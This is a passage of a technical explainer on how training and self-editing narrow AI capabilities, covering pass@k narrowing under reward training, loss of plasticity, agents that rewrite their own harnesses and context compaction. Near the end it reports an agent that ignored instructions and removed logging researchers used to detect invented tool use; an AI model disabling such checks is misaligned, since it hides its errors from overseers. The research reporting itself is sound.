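The horizon must be long enough to include the benefits of continued learning. In the two-direction example, larger step sizes start to help after about 50 steps, so the greedy schedule does better over a horizon of 10 and the patient one does better over a horizon of 500. In Avida, the benefits come only after a mutation crosses a fitness valley, and mutation rates evolved close to the best value when the valley was narrow or absent. A horizon of 100 steps may therefore be enough for one task and much too short for another.

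Lengthening the horizon weakens the pressure to give up learning ability, but only if the outer process can still find good rules. Complete runs require a lot of compute, and ELO's longer runs were unstable without imitation. Losing some learning ability makes sense if the run is about to end. For example, the patient schedule cuts its step size for the last 100 steps because there is little time left to benefit from larger ones.

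The same reasoning would apply to an agent that tuned its own learning rule or edited its own harness after each task. If it judged every change by the next few tasks, it could gradually make itself worse at learning while its scores improved. If an agent with the same goal counted results over its whole future, it would have a reason to keep learning, even if its scores were lower in the short term.

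## Reward training that narrows what a model can do

A score that covers too few training steps favors optimizers that stop learning early. A score can also cover too few attempts at a problem. Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers one attempt at a time, and the trained model usually gets more problems right on its first try. But when the original and trained models can each try every problem hundreds of times, the original often solves more.

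### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, for instance by comparing numbers or running tests. A widely used version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
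3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If one answer in eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer has an advantage of about 2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to training.

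### One attempt or many

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Suppose that before reward training, a base model can solve 90 of 100 problems, with a 5% chance of solving each one per attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 70 of those problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem (pass@1), the trained model solves 63% on average and the base model 4.5%. With 256 attempts per problem (pass@256), the trained model solves 70% and the base model about 90%. The base model is ahead from 30 attempts onward.

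The 20 problems that the trained model can't solve had contributed only one percentage point to the base model's pass@1, so losing them barely changes a single-attempt score. The trained model is the better choice for someone who reads only one answer, but a programmer who can automatically test hundreds of attempts may be better off with the base model.

### The crossing in reasoning models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing in real models. For mathematics, they mainly tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks with up to k = 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base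 model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The results were similar for programming and for mathematics problems with images.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives its scores in percent on those problems and on 821 similar problems they kept out of training.

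| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The narrowing here is much milder than in the worked example. On the training problems, pass@256 fell by 2.9 points while pass@1 more than quadrupled. But on new problems, the last 300 steps lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points and raised pass@1 by only 3.2.

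### Why rare solutions disappear

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains the crossing with an idealized model. A language model has a fixed set of strategies that it uses on all problems, and the shares of its attempts that use each strategy add up to 100%. If strategy j has an average success rate of fⱼ, then training for a time τ changes its share from wⱼ to

wⱼ exp(τfⱼ) / Σ wᵢ exp(τfᵢ).

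Reward training makes a model use its more successful strategies more often. Suppose one strategy always solves 80 of 100 problems, another always solves the remaining 20, and the model starts by using each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training makes the model use the first strategy 99.9% of the time, pass@1 rises to 79.9%. But the model now has only a 0.1% chance per attempt of solving each of the other 20 problems, so its pass@256 falls to about 85%.

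Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success rates can solve the hardest problems, the base model must have a higher pass@k than the trained one for some k. These results don't apply when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, because training can then concentrate on it without loss. They also assume a fixed set of strategies, so they don't cover training that discovers a new one.

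Training also samples only a few attempts at each problem. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that if the algorithm could average over all possible answers to a problem, it would make a correct answer more likely however rare it was. But if the model has a 1% chance of solving the problem on each attempt, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. GRPO learns nothing from those groups, while updates from easier problems keep changing the same weights. The rare solution may therefore become even less likely before training has reinforced it enough. The base model would have had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

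Many of the updates in reward training come from problems that the model already solves reliably. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs. The share of training problems that it solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

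### Falling entropy

As training concentrates probability on fewer answers, the model's entropy falls. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models without any measure to keep entropy up. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. A simple curve fitted the relation between performance R and entropy:

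R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, performance rises from 0.34 to 0.48 as entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and it can't exceed 0.50 even when entropy reaches zero.

Cui and colleagues also worked out which updates lower entropy. Rewarding a token that is already likely makes the model more certain, while rewarding an unlikely one makes it less certain. Throughout training, the model already favored most of the tokens with high advantages, so entropy kept falling.

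Later experiments suggest that this relation isn't a general law. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the task. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method pushed entropy close to zero early on, but the resulting model still solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test, compared with 77.2% for the best method. One of the two methods Cui and colleagues designed to preserve entropy did best on small models, but the accuracy of a larger model trained with it fell from 60.8% to 0.2% late in training. Low entropy often accompanies narrowing, but it is a poor measure of how many problems a model can still solve.

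### Lucky answers

Pass@k counts an answer as correct even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. This matters most when k is large. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models appear to catch up with trained ones because some of their correct answers come from faulty reasoning. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, requires both the answer and the reasoning to be correct. Another language model judged the reasoning several times for each answer, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025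 at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning for 25 GSM8K school mathematics problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had correct reasoning. Their programming results are better evidence, because base models overtook trained ones there too, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the crossing on AIME, but not all of it on other benchmarks.

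The dispute is also about how often a model must solve a problem before it counts as one the model can solve. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting the problems a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. In the worked example, the base model solves 90 problems when the required share is 5% but none when it is 50%, while the trained model solves 70 in both cases.

### Training that adds solutions

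Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training doesn't give models fundamentally new ways to reason. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear counterexample. The researchers tested a model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles in a programming language they had devised, so the model could not have seen any solutions before. It solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed because the model produced none.

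They then gave the model partial credit for each test its program passed. The model soon stopped improving with partial credit alone, but it could now produce a few complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly. The trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles in this family.

Longer training alone may not be enough to widen the range of problems a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The model's pass@1 rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but pass@1 can rise without the model solving any new problems, so these gains don't show whether the range widened.

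In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued reward training with GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Some of the gain may come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model raised pass@k well above the base model's.

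Ordinary reward training can also add solutions, but it may lose more than it adds. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that their base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer in the current group of sampled answers, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would get no training signal from such groups, so they gave wrong answers a reward of −1, which pushed the model away from its failed attempts.

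Their final method gives most weight to these problems and largely ignores those the model already solves. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the method raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 unchanged at 78.5%. GRPO reached a pass@1 of 39.6%, so preserving the rarer solutions still meant a lower pass@1. This result doesn't refute Liu's theorem, since the theorem's conditions may not hold here or the curves may cross beyond 256 attempts.

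Papers from 2026 still report trained models that beat their base models at small k but fall behind at larger k. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *INFUSER* (2026), a trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to k = 128 on four mathematics benchmarks, but fell behind at k = 4 on a test of general reasoning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reward training improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when it came directly after pretraining, but narrowed what the model could do when the model had first been trained on solutions to the same questions.

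Reward training can therefore do more than rearrange what a base model already knows, contrary to the strongest reading of the 2025 results. The narrowing still seems real and common, but it depends on the rewards, the choice of problems and the length of training. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the extent of narrowing in the largest models is less certain.

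### Whether the ability is gone

A model that fails in 256 attempts may still be able to solve the problem. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time, but it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts. Much of the measured narrowing could therefore come from abilities that the model still has but now rarely shows.

Making the model's output more random recovers only a little of what the model lost. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature until the trained model's entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Zhou predicts that raising the temperature won't help once training has driven a solution's probability close to zero. A penalty for drifting from the base model also can't directly restore the solution if the algorithm calculates the penalty from the trained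 model's own answers, which no longer include that solution.

Whether this counts as losing a capability depends on what counts as the agent. If a capability requires reliable success, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time never had the capability to begin with. But an agent that uses the model to make 256 attempts and checks each one solves the problem reliably. If training lowers the model's chance of success per attempt to 0.01%, the same agent will succeed only about 2.5% of the time. It has then lost a capability, even though its code and number of parameters are unchanged.

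Engineers who kept the base model can recover everything, and stopping training early can prevent some of the loss. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4%, close to the base model's 80.9%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%. This doesn't show that a model can recover after it has narrowed. To relearn a solution it no longer produces, a model would probably need examples from the base model or another source.

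The training algorithm, not the model, causes this loss. It is largely a side-effect loss, because a drop in success rate from 1% to zero on one problem in 100 lowers pass@1 by only 0.01 percentage points. If the objective rewarded success within 256 attempts, the same drop would lower the score by almost a full percentage point.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it occurs when a network trains for a long time on data that keep changing. It differs from forgetting earlier tasks, because the network does worse on the task it is learning now.

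Dohare and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. Their earlier preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes an experiment with a long series of tasks made from images of handwritten digits. Each task applies one new scrambling of the pixels to every image, so the network has to learn to recognize the digits again. The tasks are equally hard for a new network, so a network that kept its ability to learn should do about as well on the 800th task as on the first.

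Instead, performance got worse and more and more units stopped responding. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights don't affect that output, so its gradient is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged. Such a unit is called dead, or dormant. With a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the network's units were dead after 800 tasks.

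Methods that kept units from dying significantly reduced the loss of plasticity, which suggests that dead units are one of its causes. Dead units use as much memory as before, so the network becomes less capable without getting smaller. An engineer can easily repair a dead unit by giving it new random input weights and setting its output weights to zero, which lets it learn again without disturbing the rest of the network. Restarting the whole network would also restore its ability to learn, but would erase everything it had learned.

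A network can stop improving without having lost plasticity. During the prolonged training in *Scaling Up RL*, progress stalled several times. Training penalized the model for drifting from an older copy of itself. When the researchers replaced that copy with a more recent one and cleared the optimizer's stored state, progress resumed. One reset recovered programming performance after a sharp decline. They hadn't given the network new random weights, so it could apparently still learn, and at least part of the problem was in the training procedure.

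## Agents that cut their own memory and code

Engineers and training algorithms made most of the reductions described so far, but an agent that edits its own harness can make them itself. In Xu's September 2026 experiment, one of the four models cut its own working memory until it failed at tasks it could do at the start.

### How the experiment worked

Every model started from the same 49-line program. It contained a short prompt, a tool for running shell commands, and a loop that called the model, ran its commands and added the results to the conversation. It had no limit on how long a command could run or how much text it could return, and no way to shorten a long conversation.

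Xu then repeated three steps five times:

1. The agent attempted 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. These cover engineering at a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1), requests in simulated phone apps (GAIA2), calculations from US Treasury bulletins (OfficeQA Pro), customer service for a bank (τ³-Bench banking) and repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro).
2. The same model, on the same harness, received the complete records of those attempts with their scores. It edited the harness and updated a file of notes for later rounds.
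3. An outer program checked that the new version could complete a trial run and hadn't added too many lines. The limit fell from 500 lines in the first round to 100 in the fifth, and deletions were free.

According to the agent's prompt, the harness would be run on unseen tasks, some from different benchmarks, so the stated objective was broad. But the outer program never compared the scores of the old and new versions. It replaced the old version with any new one that ran, even if the new one was worse.

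At the end, Xu tested the harnesses on 29 to 100 held-out tasks per benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's final scores are averages over three separate runs of the whole procedure.

| Benchmark | Luna, start | Luna, final | Sol, start | Sol, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 55.17 | 55.17 | 66.67 | 84.67 |
| GAIA2 | 43.00 | 28.00 | 43.00 | 42.67 |
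| OfficeQA Pro | 54.79 | 56.85 | 66.44 | 65.30 |
| τ³-Bench banking | 28.38 | 12.16 | 51.35 | 52.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.00 | 34.00 | 51.00 | 58.33 |
| Average | 46.47 | 37.24 | 55.69 | 60.64 |

### How Luna deleted its own instructions

In the first round, Luna added compaction, which shortens an agent's working history by deleting or summarizing earlier material. Long tasks needed something like this because the model could read at most 258,400 tokens at once. Luna's version deleted old messages, and the only things it always kept were the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and the task description.

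Over the next three rounds, Luna cut the history it kept after compaction from 480,000 characters to 48,000. That is about 12,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, and less than 5% of what the model could read.

After each cut, runs became longer because the agent had lost information it needed. Luna took the longer runs as a sign that the model was repeating useless attempts, and cut the history again.

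Suppose an agent needs to see five facts together to write an answer, and each fact takes four steps to find. It can finish if it keeps the last 20 steps of its history, but if it keeps only the last 16, it loses the first fact by the time it finds the fifth. It then looks up the first again and loses the second, and so on until time runs out. The log of such a run looks like pointless repetition, but shortening the history further would make it worse.

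Luna's harness also deleted the user's request. In the phone and banking tasks, the request reached the model as a tool result, so compaction could remove it. In 89 of the 100 held-out GAIA2 runs, Luna received the request and then deleted it. Without the request, it repeatedly inspected the environment until the task timed out.

Across the five benchmarks, timeouts rose from 6% of runs to 31%. Most of the additional timeouts were on tasks that Luna had previously got wrong. When runs on the same tasks are compared, about 16% of all runs passed only with the original harness, and about half of these timed out with the final one. Another 6.5% passed only with the final harness.

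This was a mistaken reduction. Luna chose to keep less history, but the prompt had asked for a harness that would do well on unseen tasks, and the cuts made the harness do worse. Luna still ended with more code than it started with, since even the smallest final harness in the study had 221 lines.

An engineer could undo the damage at once, because the model's weights had not changed. With Codex, a harness built by engineers, Luna averaged 54.77. It is less clear whether Luna could have repaired itself, since it ran on the harness it was editing. The outer program could start a repair session, on an older harness if necessary, only if an editing session failed. Luna's versions all ran, so no repair session started.

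Luna may also have studied the evidence less thoroughly. Its five editing sessions used 2.5 million tokens of input, while each of Sol's three runs used 6.9 million to 12.8 million. But Luna could improve its harness on a simpler problem. In exploratory runs that used only Terminal-Bench tasks and allowed more reasoning, its held-out score rose from 51.72 to 62.07 whenever it had at least two rounds of editing. Xu suggests editing is hardest when the causes of failure are spread across several kinds of task.

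### How Sol gained abilities and lost one

In its first run, Sol expanded its harness from 49 lines to 430. Its average score over the three runs rose by about 5 points, almost entirely because tasks that had crashed or timed out now finished successfully.

Sol's first harness had the same flaw as Luna's. Compaction deleted the customer's request in 11 banking runs, only one of which succeeded. The flaw did less damage because Sol's harness rarely compacted the history, and never did so on GAIA2, where Luna lost many requests.

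Xu then gave Sol two more rounds on a new benchmark, Claw-Eval, which includes tasks with images and video. Each round also included 20 older tasks that Sol had already solved, to discourage edits that would make it fail them. The harness grew to 524 lines, and Sol's score on the image and video tasks rose by about 10 points.

The last edit added a rule that ended some tasks too early. In one of the repeated GAIA2 tasks, the agent had asked the user a question, received no reply and placed an order that it couldn't cancel. The messaging tool's description said that sending a message ends the agent's turn, so Sol made the harness end the task as soon as the agent messaged the user.

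The rule made GAIA2's "adaptability" tasks impossible, since they require the agent to keep working when the situation changes after its first message. Sol had solved 8 of the 20 held-out adaptability tasks before the rule and solved none with it. It also failed the one task it had previously solved in a category that tests timing. In the three categories that the repeated tasks covered, it still solved 38 of 60.

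This was also a mistake by the prompt's standard, but none of the records Sol read in that round included a task that required more work after a message. Anyone judging only by those records would have missed the loss, as in the forgetting that can occur when an agent's tasks change. This was the last round, so no later batch could expose the problem either. Deleting the rule would fix the problem.

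Small batches caused a similar narrowing in one of the exploratory runs. Given only 12 tasks per round from two benchmarks, Sol replaced its questions to users with one fixed sentence and forbade the agent from listing the options. The resulting harness solved 3 of 20 held-out tasks that required clarification. A harness developed with equally small batches from GAIA2 alone solved 14.

### Throwing away text that the agent can find again

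Sol's largest gain outside the training benchmarks was on BrowseComp-Plus, and it came from discarding information. The benchmark consists of research questions about roughly 100,000 web pages, which the agent searches as files. A broad search could print tens of millions of characters. The original harness added all of them to the conversation, which ended 65 of 100 tasks by making the next request to the model too long.

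Sol's harness shortened long outputs and showed the model how much it had removed. In one task, a search returned 1,176,087 characters and the model received 45,705. The agent then made narrower searches and eventually found the answer. Sol's score on this benchmark rose from 34 to 90, and it answered 57 of the 65 previously aborted tasks correctly. On four other benchmarks that Sol had not trained on, its average rose by only 1.58 points, which could be due to chance.

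Truncation worked because the full text was still on disk and the model had information that some of it was missing. But Luna's compaction deleted requests that the agent did not recover by inspecting its environment.

Sol also found a use for deleting its whole conversation. Before finishing a non-interactive task, its first harness started a new conversation containing only the original task and asked the model to review the result, with the files still available. According to Sol's notes, a model that can see its earlier reasoning tends to repeat it. In one OfficeQA Pro task, the model first answered 42,587 million euros. During the review, it found that a later bulletin had revised one of the figures, and it corrected the answer to 44,174 million.

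A shorter history does not always save money, though. Two of Sol's three harnesses removed old reasoning and shortened old outputs before every call to the model. This kept changing the start of the prompt, so the provider could reuse less of its earlier processing. Those runs cost $650 and $624. The third harness, which shortened the history only when it passed a threshold, cost $203.

### Context collapse

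Agents can also keep notes from one task to the next, but these can shrink abruptly if a model rewrites all of them each time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this context collapse and observed it in an agent learning to use simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the agent's notes contained 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any notes.

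In a related problem called brevity bias, methods that improve prompts tend to settle on short, general instructions. Zhang and colleagues cite work on generating software tests in which the prompts repeatedly converged on instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Such an instruction applies to almost any program but omits the details that would help with a particular one.

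The collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122 is a single case, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A controlled comparison gives a better idea of the typical loss in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues designed a method that stores each lesson as a separate item and changes only the relevant items. The agent's accuracy was 76.2% with this method and 67.3% when the model rewrote everything instead. Full rewriting was still better than having no notes, but it lost most of the benefit.

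Longer notes are not always better, either. Zhang and colleagues point out that some puzzles need only one reusable rule. Accumulated notes can also contain errors. On a test of labelling financial documents, their method reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% when the agent kept learning but could not check its answers.

### When a shorter history works better

Language models perform worse as their input gets longer, which *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) calls "context rot". According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now routinely compact their history well before it reaches the model's limit.

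An experiment at Microsoft shows why old text can be harmful. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 enter the items on hotel bills into accounting software. A task counted as complete only if the items matched the total exactly. The researchers ran 50 tasks five times with each kind of history, making 250 attempts per kind. The table also shows how many of those attempts failed for two common reasons.

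| History kept | Tasks completed (%) | Used outdated information | Stopped too early | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71.0 | 34 | 9 | 1,481 |
| Last 5 tool calls | 79.0 | 6 | 18 | 535 |
| Last 5 and a summary | 91.6 | 4 | 3 | 553 |

The software returned a new copy of the form after each step, so a full history contained many outdated copies. An agent that relied on an early copy might enter the same room charge twice. Keeping only the last five tool calls prevented most of these errors, but the agent sometimes lost track of how much was left to enter and submitted the form too soon. Adding a short summary of earlier steps largely solved this problem.

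Cutting further, to the last three tool calls with no summary, lowered the completion rate to 74.0%. Keeping ten calls raised it only to 80.0% and used about 50% more tokens than keeping five. The results come from one kind of office work, but another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern. Its completion rate rose from 88.0% with the full history to 92.0% with the last five calls, and to 94.5% when a summary was added.

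Selecting relevant text from a larger store can also help. In *Less Context, More Accuracy*, Wang (2026) tested a memory system on 500 questions about long conversation histories. A model answered 83.6% correctly with about 9,600 tokens of selected text, versus 73.2% with the full history of about 79,000 tokens. It did about as well (83.4%) when given both extracted facts and the full history. Organizing the facts therefore seems to have improved the answers, while leaving out the rest mainly saved tokens.

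In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, VG and PS (2026) tested their company's compaction software on real programming problems, using a 27-billion-parameter model with a context window of about 49,000 tokens. Compaction raised the success rate in long sessions from 41% to 53%, which was barely statistically significant. The success rate did not change in short sessions, where there was nothing to compact.

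Without compaction, about half of all sessions failed because the model used up its remaining space while reasoning about a single step. Compaction shortened the history, which left more room for reasoning. Total token use hardly changed, at 108.4 million without compaction and 108.7 million with it, but more of the tokens went to the model's own output. Omohundro's resource balance principle predicts this kind of reallocation, and in this case the reallocation made the agent more capable.

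Compaction stopped helping when VG and PS limited sessions to 45 minutes. Each summary typically took more than two and a half minutes to write, which left the agent too little time to use the extra space.

### What separates useful cuts from harmful ones

How much an agent deletes matters less than whether it still needs the material and can get it back. Lodha and colleagues removed old tool calls but never the original task, and most of what they removed was out of date. Wang's system marks old facts as no longer valid instead of deleting them, and the software that VG and PS tested keeps the full history in storage. Both systems shrink only what the model reads, so an engineer can easily reverse the change.

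*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* warns that compacting an agent's context at fixed intervals can interrupt it partway through a subtask and erase information it still needs. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes a problem much like Luna's, in which an agent whose summaries are too short has to use extra tokens and time to rediscover what it had just learned.

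The quality of the summary also matters. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that changing only the model that writes the summaries has a large effect on success at repairing software. A summary can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The model that wrote the summary listed sending the movie list as the next step, and the agent then sent every title it had found. After compaction, the agent could not distinguish this plan from an established fact.

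Agents can also lose track of whether they have finished. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents working from a summary more often continued when they should have stopped. In the hotel experiment, agents with a shortened history and no summary more often stopped too early, so which mistake an agent makes probably depends on what it can still see.

Standard tests may miss some of these losses. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, for two models that can read a million tokens, compacting at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens did not meaningfully change benchmark scores. But in recorded sessions with real users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Many user instructions appear only in the conversation. For example,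 an agent might forget that it must not change a certain file and still pass every test of the finished program. If the objective scores only the program, this is a side-effect loss.

### Testing changes before keeping them

Luna's cuts accumulated partly because the outer program didn't check whether they helped. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also had models edit their own harnesses, but tested each proposed change on two sets of tasks. The model saw records from only one set. The system kept a change only if it raised the score on at least one set and lowered it on neither.

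All nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks ended with higher scores on both sets. The largest gain was for GLM-5 on the simulated-app benchmark, where its overall success rate rose from 44.4% to 85.0%. The improvement on new tasks would probably be somewhat smaller, because the same tasks determined which changes were kept. Each harness was used on only one benchmark, so the experiment did not test whether a change that helped with one kind of work harmed another.

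A similar test would probably have rejected Luna's most harmful cuts if it had included enough tasks with users. It would have caught Sol's last rule only if it had included tasks that continue after a message. A test protects the abilities it measures, and running every version on many tasks is expensive. In Xu's study, evaluating the harnesses cost about $9,000, compared with $2,000 for developing them.

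Keeping older versions is another safeguard. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores many versions of a coding agent and lets them produce modified copies. It discards copies that can no longer edit code, since they could not continue the process. Better agents are more likely to produce copies, but every stored agent keeps some chance of doing so, so a harmful change doesn't end the search. Over 80 rounds, the best score on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

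The system still depends on accurate measurements. In one run, an agent ignored its instructions and removed the logging of special markers that Zhang and colleagues used to detect invented tool use. An agent that does this can score better without making fewer errors, and selection would then favour the version whose failures are harder to detect.

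## Agents that learn new tasks and lose old ones

An agent that tests every change before keeping it can still lose an ability if its tasks change. Suppose a customer-service agent handles only refunds for a month and edits its harness after each batch. If an edit leaves it unable to change bookings, its scores that month won't show the loss. Researchers call this forgetting, as distinct from loss of plasticity, and have studied it in neural networks since the 1980s. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, tested whether agents that modify themselves forget too.

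### Capability erosion

Yu and colleagues consider four parts of an agent that can change as it works: its workflow (the prompts and steps it follows), its library of skills, its weights and its memory. Let R be the current state of one of these parts, and let L(R) be the agent's average loss on earlier tasks, weighted by their importance. An update from R to R′ that adapts the agent to its current tasks causes capability erosion if

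L(R′) > L(R).

To explain why this happens, Yu and colleagues use the same kind of approximation that Le Cun and colleagues used to predict the effect of deleting a weight. Suppose the agent is at a minimum of its old-task loss, so that the slope there is zero. Let g be the gradient of the new-task loss and H the matrix of old-task curvatures. A step of size η that reduces the new-task loss changes the agent's state by −ηg, and the old-task loss rises by about

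½ η² gᵀHg.

Learning new tasks raises the agent's loss on old tasks a lot if it moves the parameters in a direction where that loss curves steeply, and hardly at all if the loss is flat in that direction.

For example, suppose an agent has two weights, with old-task curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and no interaction between them. The new-task gradient is 1 for each weight, and η is 0.1. The old-task loss then rises by

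½ × 0.1² × (10 × 1² + 0.1 × 1²) = 0.0505.

Changing the first weight causes 99% of this damage, but changing either weight reduces the new-task loss by about 0.1. Changing only the second weight would therefore give half the improvement with 1% of the damage.

The damage also accelerates. If the gradient stays the same, ten such steps raise the old-task loss by 5.05, 100 times as much as the first step alone. An engineer who retested the old tasks only after the first step would see almost no increase in that loss.

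*Continual Learning with Recursive Gradient Optimization* (2022) had already used a similar formula for neural networks. The formula fits weights best. For a workflow written in words, the result is only an analogy because the workflow has no gradient. The formula also assumes that the agent starts at a minimum for the old tasks. If it doesn't, learning new tasks can improve its performance on old ones. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that many measures of forgetting fail to separate this benefit, called backward transfer, from the loss of earlier knowledge.

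### Adding a preservation penalty

Yu and colleagues propose choosing the update that minimizes

new-task loss + λ × preservation penalty,

where the penalty grows as the agent moves away from what its old tasks need, and λ determines how much the penalty counts.

In the two-weight example, suppose the new-task loss has a curvature of 1 for each weight, and the penalty is λ times the rise in old-task loss. Without the penalty, the best update changes both weights by 1, which reduces the new-task loss by 1 and raises the old-task loss by 5.05. With λ = 1, the best update changes the first weight by 0.09 and the second by 0.91. The new-task loss then falls by 0.58 and the old-task loss rises by 0.08, so the agent gives up 42% of the improvement and avoids 98% of the damage. Raising λ to 10 reduces the damage to 0.01 but also reduces the improvement to 0.38.

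In practice, engineers have to estimate what performance on the old tasks depends on. Elastic weight consolidation, a common method for weights, estimates how important each weight was to earlier tasks and penalizes the square of its change in proportion to that importance.

### Workflows, skills, weights and memories

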